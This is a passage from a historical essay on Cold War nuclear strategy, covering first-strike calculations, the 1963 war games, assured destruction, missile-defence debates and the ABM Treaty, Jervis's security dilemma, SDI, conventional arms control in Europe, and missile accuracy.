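Every target in this plan was "soft", with little or no protection against blast. The plan also depended on the bombers arriving undetected and on knowing where the missiles were, and planners could at the time target only four of the eight suspected sites. Kaysen estimated in his appendix that even a few megatons on American cities would kill 5 to 13 million people, because New York and Chicago were so easy to destroy. He thought the plan had a fair chance of substantial success, but he called his sketch crude and asked for proper studies.

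He also found a weakness in the procedure for recalling bombers, which was meant to make false alarms safe. Aircraft in the first wave took about six hours to reach the point where they would turn back unless ordered to continue. After returning, they needed about eight more hours on the ground before they were ready again. A government that recalled them would therefore be weaker for much of a day in the middle of a crisis. That gave it a reason to go ahead with the attack, and might make it reluctant to accept that the alarm was false.

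*New Documents from the Kennedy Administration* (Burr, 2001) reports that President Kennedy met General Power of SAC on 20 September. Power doubted the low estimates of Soviet missiles and advised striking first if nuclear war was inevitable, once the United States had located the main Soviet nuclear targets. Kennedy wanted to know how quickly the Soviet Union could fire its missiles. A week later he learned that it would take 5 to 10 minutes with crews on alert and fuel loaded, and up to three hours on routine standby. In October General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, defended the existing plan. He said a more flexible one was difficult because too few American weapons could survive an attack, and weapons that cannot survive one have to be used early. The government did not adopt Kaysen's plan, and Khrushchev withdrew his deadline over Berlin.

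The National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014), based on a partly declassified summary, shows that a White House briefing of 20 July 1961 concerned a Soviet surprise attack and American retaliation. The American Prospect (1994) had interpreted the briefing as a plan for an American nuclear attack in 1963. Kaysen's memorandum is better evidence of the temptation to strike first, since it shows that a White House official could make a serious case for doing so while Soviet weapons were few and exposed.

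### The war games of 1963

The July briefing came from the Net Evaluation Subcommittee, a small, secret body under the National Security Council that estimated each year what a nuclear war would do to both countries. Its 1962 report included a scenario in which the United States started the war, and concluded that the balance afterwards would favour the United States, but its conclusions a year later were very different.

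For the Net Evaluation Subcommittee's *Oral Report* (1963), officers played out two wars for each year from 1964 to 1968, one starting with a Soviet attack and the other with an American attack. They assumed that both sides had been on high alert for days, that neither would fire its missiles until an enemy weapon had exploded on its territory, and that the United States knew the location of at least 90 per cent of Soviet intercontinental missile sites.

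If the Soviet Union had struck first in 1964, 409 of its weapons would have reached the United States and killed 93 million people. If the United States had struck first, 108 would have arrived and killed 63 million. Striking first would have stopped about three-quarters of the Soviet weapons but prevented only about a third of the American deaths, because the surviving weapons would all have gone to cities. About 140 million Soviets would have died whichever side struck first.

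If only deaths count as losses, these numbers fit Ellsberg's formula, in which F is the loss from striking first and S is the loss from being struck first.

| Country deciding, and date of the war | F (millions of its people killed) | S (millions of its people killed) | Threshold F/S |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1961, if Kaysen's attack nearly succeeded | 5–13 | 48–71 | 0.07–0.27 |
| United States, 1964 | 63 | 93 | 0.68 |
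| Soviet Union, 1964 | about 140 | about 140 | about 1 |

The 1961 row is very rough. Its value for S comes from the July briefing, which described a Soviet attack in 1963, and its value for F comes from a surprise U.S. attack in which almost everything worked. In 1963 the officers did not assume that the United States would achieve such surprise, so part of the rise from 1961 to 1964 is due to the change of scenario.

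The officers also modelled a much stronger American force for 1968. It could destroy 99 per cent of the unprotected Soviet missiles at known locations and 98 per cent of the hardened ones. Air defences stopped 95 per cent of Soviet bombs, and 23 cities had missile defences and blast shelters for 34 million people. After an American first strike, 106 Soviet weapons still got through and killed 51 million people. Somewhat less than half of the explosive power came from land-based missiles that the attack had missed or the Americans had not located well enough. The rest came from submarines and aircraft.

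Cities gained much less from protection than missiles did. In another test, an attacker striking the 23 defended cities directly needed some 3,600 warheads just to exhaust the defences. But the attacker could instead explode 136 ten-megaton warheads on the ground outside the defended areas, and the fallout would kill 47 million people in the cities. Simple fallout shelters would have saved 30 million of them.

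General Leon Johnson, the subcommittee's director, presented the results to the National Security Council on 12 September 1963. According to the National Security Archive's summary of the record, Kennedy concluded that the two countries had reached a nuclear stalemate and that pre-emption no longer offered an advantage. The Office of the Historian also finds that participants agreed an American pre-emptive strike would be futile. Johnson said that nuclear war was now impossible if rational men controlled governments. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, disagreed. He argued that if each side believed the other would never use its weapons, one of them might be tempted to push the other too far. Rusk's objection is serious because hardening does not settle the disputes that lead governments to push each other that far.

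### Hardening or numbers?

Hardened Soviet silos explain only a small part of what Kennedy heard. The subcommittee expected them to make up about two-thirds of the Soviet intercontinental missile force by 1968, but it described the Soviet weapons of the first years as few and vulnerable. The estimate of 63 million American deaths was for a war in 1964, before most of the expected hardening.

The number of launchers had grown sooner. The Soviet Union had 10 to 25 intercontinental missile launchers by the American estimate of September 1961, and nearly 200 by the end of 1964. Suppose an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each exposed launcher. With 20 launchers, an average of two survive, and the attacker has about a 12 per cent chance of destroying them all. With 200, an average of 20 survive, and the chance of destroying them all is less than one in a billion. If the defender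 instead hardens the original 20, so that the chance of destroying each falls to 20 per cent, an average of 16 survive, or 160 if it also expands the force to 200.

An increase from two expected surviving weapons to 20 may be enough to deter an attacker who cannot accept the loss of even a few cities. The United States seems to have been roughly in that position in 1963. The test of the stronger force supports this, since the officers assumed that Soviet silos provided almost no benefit and still estimated 51 million deaths. Submarines, and missiles that the Americans could not find, mattered more in that test than silos.

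Hardening mattered more on the American side, though less in 1964 than the attention paid to Minuteman might suggest. The subcommittee found that the Soviet Union could at best reduce American retaliation to a limited extent, and concluded that the most likely Soviet strategy was therefore deterrence. But bombers delivered four-fifths of the explosive power in the hypothetical American attacks of 1964, and still about half in those of 1968. Explosive power overstates the bombers' share because they carried larger weapons than missiles. Even so, the United States relied heavily in 1964 on getting aircraft off the ground in time, which SAC could do after days of alert but might not have managed in a surprise attack. Silos and submarines gradually removed that dependence. Soviet testimony, which historians collected much later, is a better guide to how this looked from Moscow.

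The subcommittee's verdict changed within a year, too quickly for new silos, or even new missiles, to fully explain it. Attitudes had also changed. The subcommittee had asked in its 1962 report which side would be stronger after the war, and Kaysen had already objected to planners who called a war won because the enemy had lost more. In June 1962 or shortly before, McNamara wrote that a country's relative position after such a war meant little to him when each side could destroy the other's civilisation. In February 1963 McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, said that planners who thought this way were living in a "total dreamland".

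### Assured destruction

In 1961 McNamara wanted retaliation to begin with Soviet military targets, with part of the force held back to threaten cities. In November 1962 he ranked this aim below having a protected force that could survive any likely attack and then destroy Soviet urban society. The next year he called this requirement "assured destruction". The United States had to be able to destroy the Soviet government, its military controls, and a large part of the population and economy after a well-planned Soviet surprise attack on its own nuclear forces. By the late 1960s he put that part at a fifth to a quarter of the population and half of industry.

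The standard gave the Pentagon a way to decide how many weapons were enough. Analysts estimated how many would survive the worst Soviet attack they thought possible and how much damage those weapons could do. Once that damage reached the required level, further weapons added little. By this reasoning, making existing missiles harder to destroy could be as useful as buying more.

McNamara said that the calculation did not describe where American weapons would be aimed in a war. It also did not determine the size of the missile force, since he had recommended 1,000 Minuteman and 656 Polaris missiles two years earlier for other reasons. It was more useful as an argument against enlarging the force. He rejected a full first-strike capability because he thought it was unattainable and that trying to build one would intensify the arms race.

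A force that passes this test may still frighten the other side. The test measures what would survive a Soviet attack, but not what the same force could do to Soviet weapons if the United States struck first. In December 1961 McNamara's comptroller, Charles Hitch, had noticed that the forces proposed in one Pentagon study all had some first-strike capability. The standard did not include Ellsberg's condition that a state should protect its weapons without making them much better at striking first. Builder and colleagues made a different criticism, that the standard had led analysts to concentrate on an all-out surprise attack and neglect smaller attacks, which might be more likely.

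### Striking first after the stalemate

The war plans changed less than the arguments in Washington. SIOP-63 took effect on 1 August 1962, and the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* shows that the Joint Chiefs wanted only minor changes for its successor. Burr (2000), in *U.S. Planning for War in Europe, 1963-64*, describes one SIOP-63 option, an attack limited to nuclear targets, as little different from a first strike. Senior officials wanted it ready in case the Soviet Union was about to attack. The National Security Archive confirms that the plans kept a pre-emptive option after Kennedy's meeting in September 1963.

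This was more consistent than it looks. With 63 million deaths from striking first and 93 million from waiting, a government that was certain of an attack could still hope to save 30 million people by acting first. Hardening and larger numbers had raised the threshold, the chance of attack above which striking first would be expected to save lives, to about two-thirds, but the option becomes worthless only when the threshold reaches 1. Very few kinds of warning, however, could justify putting the chance of attack above two-thirds, and a mistaken first strike would have started the war.

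At a briefing in May 1964, officers at the US Air Force's European headquarters still held the older view of surprise attack, saying that in a nuclear war in Europe the "side that hits first will win". Most of their aircraft stood on ordinary airfields within easy reach of Soviet missiles and bombers, much as SAC's had in the early 1950s.

Llewellyn Thompson, the State Department's leading expert on the Soviet Union, had urged moderation during the Cuban missile crisis. In December 1964 he wrote that a Soviet invasion of Western Europe was a remote possibility, but that if it happened, the United States should respond with a nuclear first strike on the Soviet Union, because the Soviet leaders would otherwise strike first. He admitted that the United States might also lose.

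## Defending missiles, defending cities and defending borders, 1967–1991

In 1966 the Soviet Union was building a missile defence around Moscow, and the American military chiefs wanted one for 25 of their own country's cities. An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system tracks incoming warheads by radar and fires interceptor missiles to destroy them. McNamara and many arms-control specialists came to believe that defending cities would alarm a rival, even though interceptors seem less threatening than other weapons because they can do nothing until someone else attacks. They thought that defending missile silos need not cause the same alarm.

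### The same interceptors in two places

Suppose country B has 1,000 missiles in silos, each with one warhead. Country A can destroy 900 of them in a first strike, and B then fires the other 100 at A's cities. A defence over those cities that can stop 80 warheads reduces the number A must expect to arrive from 100 to 20.

If B strikes first, it fires all 1,000 warheads, and 920 arrive. A's defence therefore stops 80 per cent of a weakened retaliation but only 8 per cent of a full attack. If losses are proportional to the warheads that arrive, A's loss from striking first (F) falls from 100 to 20, but its loss from being struck first (S) falls only from 1,000 to 920. Ellsberg's threshold for a first strike drops from 0.1 to about 0.02. In reality the contrast would be greater because the first warheads would go to the largest cities, so 920 would do almost as much damage as 1,000, while 20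 would do much less than 100.

B's leaders cannot be sure why A wants the defence, but they see that it helps A most if A attacks. They may respond by building more missiles or planning to launch them at the first warning.

Now suppose B puts the same interceptors around its own silos. A fires one warhead at each silo, with a 90 per cent chance of destroying it. The interceptors stop 80 warheads, which saves 72 missiles on average, so B can retaliate with 172 instead of 100. These interceptors do not protect B's cities, so they give B no new reason to strike first.

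A's city defence threatens B much less if B's missiles are hard to destroy. If 900 survive the first strike instead of 100, A's interceptors cut B's retaliation from 900 warheads to 820, still far more than A could accept.

### The price of protecting people

Glenn Kent, an Air Force general who later co-wrote RAND's calculus of first-strike stability, spent much of 1964 working out what it would cost to keep Americans alive in a nuclear war. *Thinking About America's Defense* (Kent 2008) traces the work to a mistake in an Army analysis of its new anti-missile system, Nike-X. The Army assumed that the Soviet Union would send two missiles to each target, each carrying one warhead and nine decoys that radar could not distinguish from it. Each site had 40 interceptors and would fire two at each of the 20 objects. If each interceptor had an even chance of destroying its target, the chance of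 stopping both warheads was 56 per cent.

But Soviet planners could watch the Army build the sites and then send a third missile, which no interceptors would be left to stop. They could also attack somewhere undefended. Kent had taken Schelling's course at Harvard and remembered his advice to ask which side has the last move.

Robert Prim and Thornton Read, analysts at Bell Telephone Laboratories, had worked out that if the attacker moves last, the defender should place its interceptors so that an attacking missile can expect to destroy the same value at any defended target. In one of Kent's examples, 200 million people live in 1,600 target areas. An attacker needs 400 missiles to destroy the areas where half of them live if there is no defence, and 1,000 if there is a defence of this kind. If every missile carries nine decoys, however, the defence needs about 11,000 interceptors, and the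 attacker can offset them all with 600 more missiles.

The 1964 study covered shelters, bomber defence, anti-submarine forces and attacks on Soviet missiles as well as Nike-X. Kent's team found that the United States would have to spend $28 billion, including $12.8 billion on missile defence, for 70 per cent of its people to survive a given Soviet attack. If the Soviet Union then bought more missiles, the United States would have to spend about $2 for each Soviet dollar to keep survival at 70 per cent, and probably $6 to keep it at 90 per cent. The published ratios were only 0.8 and 1.7 because they used the official exchange rate for the rouble. Kent says McNamara saw the higher ratios.

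McNamara concluded that the United States would probably lose this race and should avoid it. He also realised that critics would describe 70 per cent survival as 60 million dead. He suggested negotiating a treaty with the Soviet Union to limit nationwide defences, which might lead to limits on offensive weapons.

### McNamara against the Joint Chiefs

Two years later the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked for Nike-X anyway. McNamara, in *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, set out two versions for the mid-1970s, one with close defence of 25 cities for $9.9 billion and one with close defence of 50 for $19.4 billion. He expected the real costs to be 50 to 100 per cent higher. His analysts estimated American deaths, in millions, in a war in 1976:

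| American defence and Soviet response | Soviet Union strikes first | United States strikes first |
|---|---|---|
| No missile defence | 100 | 80 |
| 25 cities, no response | 15 | 15 |
| 50 cities, no response | 10 | 5 |
| 25 cities, 200 more Soviet mobile missiles | 90 | 75 |
| 50 cities, 650 more Soviet mobile missiles | 75 | 70 |

McNamara thought that Soviet planners would look mainly at the last column. If their retaliation would kill 5 million Americans instead of 80 million, they could no longer count on it to deter an American first strike.

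Ellsberg's simple threshold hardly shows this danger. It is 0.8 without a defence, 1 with 25 cities defended and 0.5 with 50, because the analysts assumed that both systems would work well even against a full Soviet attack. The danger appears once the calculation also includes losses when neither side strikes. Suppose an American government is losing a war in Europe and considers that defeat as bad as 5 million deaths. With 50 cities defended, its threshold falls to zero, so it would do at least as well by striking as by waiting, even if it expected no Soviet attack. Without a defence, the threshold is still 0.79.

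The cost comparison depended on how many American deaths the Soviet leaders thought they had to threaten. If 22 million were enough, a dollar of Soviet mobile missiles would offset four dollars of American defence. At 44 million, the costs would be equal. At 66 million, the Soviet Union would have to spend $1.67 for each American dollar. Defence was therefore cheaper at about the level of loss where Kent remembered offence being cheaper by two to one. In both sets of estimates, defence becomes a worse bargain as the defender tries to save more people, but they don't show that offence is always cheaper.

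President Johnson heard both sides of the ABM debate in Austin, Texas, on 6 December 1966. According to the Office of the Historian's *Draft Notes of Meeting* (1966), General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said that nobody could confidently predict how the Soviet Union would respond to Nike-X, and that a response would use up Soviet resources. He said Nike-X might save 30 to 50 million lives. He also thought it would show that the United States was not planning a first strike, since a country that built only offensive weapons might seem to care only about attack. McNamara found it "inconceivable" that the Soviet Union would not respond. *Notes on Meeting with the President in Austin, Texas, December 6, 1966* (1966) includes another record of the day, in which General John McConnell of the Air Force argued for a new missile because $2.5 million spent on offence could make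 the Soviet Union spend $80 million on defence. McNamara replied that this was exactly his point about ABM.

His best evidence for such a response came from the United States. The Pentagon had already sped up the Poseidon submarine missile and decided to give Minuteman III three separately aimed warheads because Soviet defences might be coming. Some of this was a response to a misunderstanding of the Tallinn system, a set of Soviet sites that American intelligence agencies disagreed about and that turned out to be for shooting down aircraft. Kent recalls that war planners had assigned 200 warheads to about 40 suspected sites. He calculated that this made sense if, at worst, each site had 15 interceptors with an 80 per cent chance of success each. Out of 1,000 American warheads, 520 would then reach other targets if none were aimed at the sites, and nearly 700 would if 160 to 200 were.

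### From Sentinel to the ABM Treaty

Johnson chose a small missile defence system, which McNamara announced in a speech in San Francisco on 18 September 1967. Earlier in the speech, quoted in the U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967), McNamara warned of a "nuclear action-reaction phenomenon": if the United States built a heavy defence, the Soviet Union would build enough missiles to cancel it out. The Michigan Daily's *McNamara Discloses ABM To Prepare For Possible China Attack* (1967) put the small system's cost at $5 billion.

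China had no missile that could reach the United States, but McNamara had estimated that 25 such missiles might one day kill 5 million Americans, and that a light defence could prevent all those deaths. The system, soon named Sentinel, was mainly meant to protect cities. It could also protect Minuteman silos, as Rostow (1967) had told the president a month earlier in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson*.

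President Richard Nixon reversed these priorities in March 1969, renamed the system Safeguard and moved its sites away from major cities. In *Press Conference No. 4* he explained that even a heavy system could not adequately defend the cities, so the best way to save lives was to protect the forces that deterred war. According to *Foreign Relations of the United States*, he had privately asked whether a thick defence would give any protection against a surprise attack, and David Packard, the deputy defence secretary, had answered "only a little".

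In theory, the case for defending silos was stronger. In the worst case McNamara considered, with accurate Soviet missiles carrying six warheads each, 90 of the 1,000 Minuteman missiles would survive an attack in 1974. A light defence would raise this to 280, or to about 190 if the Soviet Union destroyed the radars first. Senator Edmund Muskie doubted that Safeguard was worth the risk. He argued in the Congressional Record that Soviet planners would assume it worked perfectly and could cancel its benefit with a few months' missile production.

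The equipment also made it hard to separate defending missiles from defending cities. Nike-X's short-range interceptor, Sprint, could protect only what was within about 25 miles. The long-range interceptor, Spartan, was designed to reach more than 400 nautical miles, so a Spartan battery beside a silo field could also cover distant cities. Soviet leaders might see a dozen sites with powerful radars as the start of a national defence, whatever Nixon said they were for.

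The ABM Treaty, signed in Moscow on 26 May 1972, limited the defence of both missiles and cities. It barred each country from defending its whole territory or building a base for such a defence (*Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet*, University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, 1972). Each could have two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the two sites had to be at least 1,300 km apart, which stopped either country from joining them into a larger defence. A 1974 protocol reduced the allowance to one site each.

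The negotiators also tried to prevent either side from expanding its defenses quickly. They banned interceptors based at sea, in the air, in space or on vehicles, as well as launchers that could reload rapidly. Large radars take years to build, so a side that already had them could expand faster. New early-warning radars therefore had to be at the edge of the country and face outward, where they would be less useful for guiding interceptors. The Soviet Union broke this rule with a radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, and admitted the violation in 1989.

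The Soviet Union kept its site at Moscow. Defending a city does not fit well with the argument for protecting only missiles, although 100 interceptors could do little against an American attack with thousands of warheads. The United States opened a site near Grand Forks, North Dakota, in September 1975, and Congress voted almost at once to close it.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017), which campaigns for arms control, credits the treaty with contributing to stability and making later reductions possible. The claim about reductions is reasonable, since governments give up missiles more readily if the other side cannot shoot down the rest. But both countries continued to add thousands of long-range warheads until the 1980s. The United States had justified multiple warheads as a way through Soviet defences, yet it kept building them after the treaty ruled out all but token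 defences. Each side's reaction to the other therefore better explains why the programmes started than why they continued.

### Jervis's four worlds

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) placed this debate within a general theory of when states can protect themselves without frightening others. The security dilemma is that many steps that make one state safer make others less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbors. Before the First World War, however, Britain needed a navy large enough to protect its shipping, and a navy that size could also cut off German trade.

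Jervis, an American political scientist, argued that the strength of the dilemma depends on two variables. The first is whether attack or defence has the advantage, which he divided into two questions. One is whether defending costs less than a dollar for every dollar the other side spends on attack. If it does, an arms race tends to die down, because each side answers the other's increase with a smaller one, as in Schelling's spiral of fear when both sides react weakly. The other question is whether it is better to attack or to wait with existing forces, and this matters more for first-strike stability.

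His second variable is whether the weapons that protect a state can be told apart from those that let it attack. If they can, a peaceful state can buy only defensive weapons, and its neighbours will recognise it as peaceful. An aggressor has to buy something else, which gives the neighbours warning. Governments can also agree to ban the offensive weapons. The two variables together give four possible worlds:

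| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive weapons look alike** | Doubly dangerous. Peaceful states arm and act like aggressors. Nuclear version: both sides rely on exposed weapons aimed at each other's. | The dilemma is milder, and peaceful states may both feel safe. Nuclear version: well-protected land missiles with single warheads. |
| **They can be told apart** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible and states must watch each other. Nuclear version: missile submarines that the other side can find. | Doubly stable. Nuclear version: missile submarines that nobody can find, and no belief in limited nuclear war. |

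Jervis thought that most periods of history came closest to the case in which defence has the advantage but offensive and defensive weapons look alike. Fortifications usually made attack harder than defence, but states also had armies and mobile guns that could be used to attack.

Jervis argued that nuclear weapons reverse the usual meanings of "offensive" and "defensive". Neither superpower could protect its people, but safe retaliatory forces on both sides had much the same effect as a strong defence. A weapon that threatens only cities is then defensive, as Schelling had also concluded. Jervis reasoned that its owner can credibly threaten to use it only in reply to an attack on itself or its closest allies. A system that protects cities is offensive because it frees its owner from the fear of retaliation. Under this rule, very accurate warheads and even civilian shelters are offensive,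 while hardened silos and warning systems are purely defensive. Jervis used the same reasoning to explain why some arms controllers opposed ABM systems for cities but supported them for missile fields.

Land-based missiles fit badly into this scheme because they can destroy either cities or other missiles. Submarine-launched missiles fit better. In 1978 they were probably still too inaccurate to destroy many military targets, and they were unsuited to attacking other submarines. Each side could therefore build as many as it liked without the other having to respond. A peaceful state could also give up research on hunting submarines, although it might want to do some to learn how safe its own submarines were.

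Jervis himself raised a serious difficulty, which is that if leaders believe they can limit a nuclear war to a few controlled strikes, submarine missiles become useful for changing the status quo as well as defending it, and the distinction between offence and defence largely disappears. He replied that the United States could discourage this belief by insisting that any nuclear war would get out of control. American leaders would have found that hard to say, since they were also threatening to use nuclear weapons first if they were losing a war in Europe.

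The years before 1914 pose another problem for the theory. Jervis says they resembled the doubly dangerous world because leaders thought attack had a great advantage, but would have been doubly stable if those leaders had understood their machine guns and trenches. Elsewhere he writes that nobody could have told offensive weapons and strategies from defensive ones in Europe for most of that period. The theory may still be right about how leaders act on their beliefs about attack and defence, but it is less useful for predicting what those beliefs will be.

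### Objections to mutual vulnerability

Many people found it perverse to call a bomb aimed at a city defensive and a bomb shelter offensive. Johnson and McNamara proposed limits on missile defence to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967. He answered angrily that defence was moral and attack immoral. His government accepted the American view within five years, but kept spending heavily on air defence and shelters.

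Some American strategists agreed with what Kosygin had said in 1967. Donald Brennan, who popularised the mocking abbreviation MAD for "mutual assured destruction", argued in 1969 that money for more offensive missiles would be better spent on defences. Defences would reduce what the Soviet Union could gain by attacking and make the United States less dependent on threatening Soviet cities. Fred Iklé, who became head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1973, compared the policy of threatening cities to the mass killing of hostages. He also thought it dangerous, because it had to work every time for as long as the weapons existed, through accidents and changes of government. If it failed once, neither country would have any protection.

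The moral objection is strong, but it assumes that a defence would save people. McNamara estimated that defending 25 cities would save 85 million Americans if the Soviet Union did not respond to the deployment, and 10 million if it did. Someone who accepts the second figure can still think it wrong to threaten cities, but then the remedy is fewer offensive weapons, and interceptors alone do not achieve that. Iklé's point about accidents is harder to answer. A small defence could stop a single missile launched by mistake without threatening a large retaliatory force, and McNamara himself listed this among the good uses of ABM.

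### The Strategic Defense Initiative

President Ronald Reagan took up the moral objection in a televised speech on 23 March 1983, asking whether it would not be better to save lives than to avenge them. He called on scientists to make nuclear missiles useless. The research programme that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), studied lasers, particle beams and interceptors in space that might destroy missiles soon after launch, before they released their warheads and decoys.

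Reagan admitted in the speech that defences might look aggressive if a country combined them with offensive weapons. Four days later Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, said the United States wanted defences so that it could strike first and escape retaliation.

Reagan hoped that both countries would eventually give up their missiles, but cutting missiles while building defences can be dangerous along the way. In the earlier example, B starts with 1,000 missiles, a first strike leaves 100, and a defence that stops 80 warheads lets 20 through. If both sides cut to 100 missiles and a first strike still destroys nine-tenths of B's, B has ten left and the same defence stops them all. The cuts would be safe only if the remaining missiles were much harder to destroy.

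Paul Nitze, who had helped to negotiate the ABM Treaty and now advised Reagan's government, proposed three tests for missile defences in a speech in Philadelphia in February 1985. A defence should be effective against a determined attack. It should be survivable, because a vulnerable defence would tempt the other side to strike first. Satellites are at risk because they follow predictable paths over enemy territory, and the side that shoots first may blind the other. Adding more defence should also cost less than adding the missiles needed to overcome it, since otherwise the other side would build those missiles.

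The last test turned Kent's cost ratio into a condition for deployment. Later in 1985, Congress made survivability and cost legal conditions for deploying any such system. A defence that passed all of Nitze's tests could still be dangerous if only one side had it, because an effective, durable and cheap defence would worry a rival most. Nitze therefore wanted the two countries to move towards defences together, by agreement.

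At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev discussed abolishing nuclear weapons, but the talks failed when Gorbachev insisted on confining SDI research to laboratories for ten years. In February 1987 he agreed to negotiate on medium-range missiles in Europe separately from SDI, and the two leaders signed a treaty on them that December. By then the American Physical Society had reported that judging whether laser and particle-beam weapons could work would take at least ten more years of research. In January 1991 President George H. W. Bush redirected the programme towards stopping attacks by up to 200 warheads. The United States spent roughly $30 billion on SDI by 1993 but deployed none of its space weapons, so nobody learned whether one could pass Nitze's tests. Critics now apply those tests to Golden Dome, the national missile defence announced in 2025.

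### Defending borders in Europe

The usual labels of "offensive" and "defensive" might still apply to tanks and troops. Jervis suggested that a purely defensive weapon can keep an enemy out but cannot enter the enemy's territory, and that the best sign of such a weapon is that it cannot move. His examples included forts, fixed guns and the Russian railway gauge, which is wider than that of neighbouring countries and so slows an army's supply trains in either direction. Writers on AI who propose "active shields" are looking for a similar property in software and machines.

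From the 1970s several West European researchers proposed armies built on this principle, which became known as non-offensive defence. Horst Afheldt in West Germany wanted to cover the country with small teams of infantry carrying anti-tank missiles. The teams would know the ground and offer no large target for a nuclear weapon. Other plans added minefields, barriers and a limited number of tanks to support the infantry. Anders Boserup, a Danish researcher, said that each side's defence should be stronger than the other side's attack. Suppose two armies each have a strength of 100 in both attack and defence. If both replace tanks with barriers and anti-tank missiles until they are worth 60 in attack and 120 in defence, neither can expect to win by invading, so neither has to trust the other.

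NATO commanders objected that small teams might delay an invasion but could not retake lost ground, and that West Germany was too narrow to give up much territory. They also argued that an attacker that kept its tanks and artillery could concentrate them and break through at one point. NATO was instead developing plans to strike Soviet reinforcements far behind the front, before they could arrive.

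The more basic objection is that the same weapon can be used to attack or defend. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish diplomat at the disarmament talks between the world wars, said that whether a weapon was offensive or defensive depended on which end of it you were looking at. Jervis collected supporting examples. Tanks led the German attack on France in 1940, but a French reserve of tanks might have stopped it. Anti-aircraft missiles can only be used when enemy aircraft come within range, but Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them. Forts can also help an aggressor. In 1936 the German foreign minister expected Central European countries to change their policies once German fortifications kept France out. The forts would protect Germany's western border while it dealt with its neighbours to the east, much as city defences might protect a nuclear power that struck first.

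Jack Levy took these doubts further in 1984, when he found that writers used "offensive advantage" in so many senses that they could not agree which periods of history had it. Keir Lieber argued in 2000 that major inventions such as railways and tanks had not favoured attack or defence as the theory expected, and had little effect on when states went to war. These criticisms weaken broad claims about whole eras more than the narrower claim that some forces, in a particular place, are better suited to attack than defence, or the reverse. Even the quarrelling delegates of the 1930s mostly agreed that heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns were especially useful to an attacker. In 1922 the United States had promised not to fortify its western Pacific islands, because a fortified base there would have helped its fleet to attack Japan. It refused to include Hawaii, which was too far away to threaten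 anyone.

Gorbachev adopted much of the language of non-offensive defence. In December 1988 he told the United Nations that he would cut 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe, along with units trained for landings and river crossings. Western governments noticed that he was withdrawing forces that a purely defensive army has little need for.

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe followed on 19 November 1990. Its 22 signatories stated that they wanted to eliminate the ability to launch a surprise attack or a large-scale offensive. They avoided the argument over definitions by limiting five kinds of equipment that such an attack would need. NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact could each have up to 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals.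 The treaty also limited vehicles that carry bridges, but not mines, fortifications or portable anti-tank missiles.

The equal limits mainly required cuts from the Warsaw Pact, which by its own count in early 1989 had about 59,000 tanks to NATO's 31,000. Before signing, the Soviet Union moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Urals, outside the area the treaty covered. It could still bring them back, but only by rail over long distances, where satellites could see them. Governments had destroyed more than 50,000 pieces of equipment by the end of 1995. The treaty contributed little to ending the danger of a Soviet invasion, since the Warsaw Pact had dissolved in July 1991, a year before the treaty took effect.

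## Missile accuracy against hardened silos, 1970–1991

A silo protects its missile only if enemy warheads land too far away to destroy it, as most would have in the 1960s. During the next decade, American and Soviet engineers improved missile guidance and put several warheads on each missile. By 1980, many people in Washington believed that a Soviet first strike could destroy almost every American land-based missile, and the US government spent years looking for a safer way to base these missiles. Soviet documents and interviews that became available after the Cold War suggest that the danger was much smaller than it seemed, and that Soviet missiles were more vulnerable than American ones.

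### Better guidance and more warheads

Take a silo with a lethal radius of 300 metres, which is roughly right for a half-megaton warhead and a strengthened Minuteman silo. If no warhead malfunctions, the formula that analysts had used since the 1950s gives these chances of destroying it:

| CEP of the warheads | One warhead | Two warheads |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 6% | 12% |
| 400 m | 32% | 54% |
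| 200 m | 79% | 96% |

Silo hardening could not keep up with these gains in accuracy. To offset a reduction in miss distance from 1,000 metres to 200, the defender would have to cut the warhead's lethal radius to a fifth, which would require a silo about 125 times as strong.

Builder and colleagues reported that the CEP had fallen from about 1,500 metres for the first Minuteman to between 300 and 430 metres for Minuteman III by 1975, and the Air Force expected to reduce it to about 200 metres.

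Minuteman III entered service in 1970 with three warheads, each with its own target. Such warheads are called multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs. After the main rocket burns out, a small stage changes speed and direction between releases, so each warhead follows a different path. One missile's targets could lie anywhere in an area of about 560 by 1,700 km.

Suppose that each side has 1,000 warheads with a CEP of 200 metres. If every warhead has its own missile and silo, an attacker that fires all of them destroys about 790 missiles. The attacker then has no warheads left, and the victim has about 210. If each side instead carries its warheads on 100 missiles, ten on each, the attacker can aim two warheads at every silo by firing only 20 missiles. The victim is left with about 4.4 missiles on average, carrying 44 warheads, and the attacker still has 800 warheads.

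A missile with ten warheads is therefore both more effective in an attack and more attractive as a target. It can destroy nearly five enemy missiles, and the enemy needs only two warheads to destroy all ten of its own. This gives its owner a reason to fire it early, and the other side knows that.

Governments built such missiles partly because ten warheads on one missile need far less guidance equipment than ten separate missiles. Arms control strengthened the incentive. The 1972 agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) and the 1979 SALT II treaty mainly limited launchers, because satellites could count them, so each side got more from its allowance by loading each launcher more heavily. In his RAND memoir, Kent describes his long campaign to limit total missile volume instead, since a huge Soviet SS-18 counted the same as a much smaller Minuteman. In the early 1970s he told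 the White House that all four options it had asked him to assess had this fault, and the White House shelved his report.

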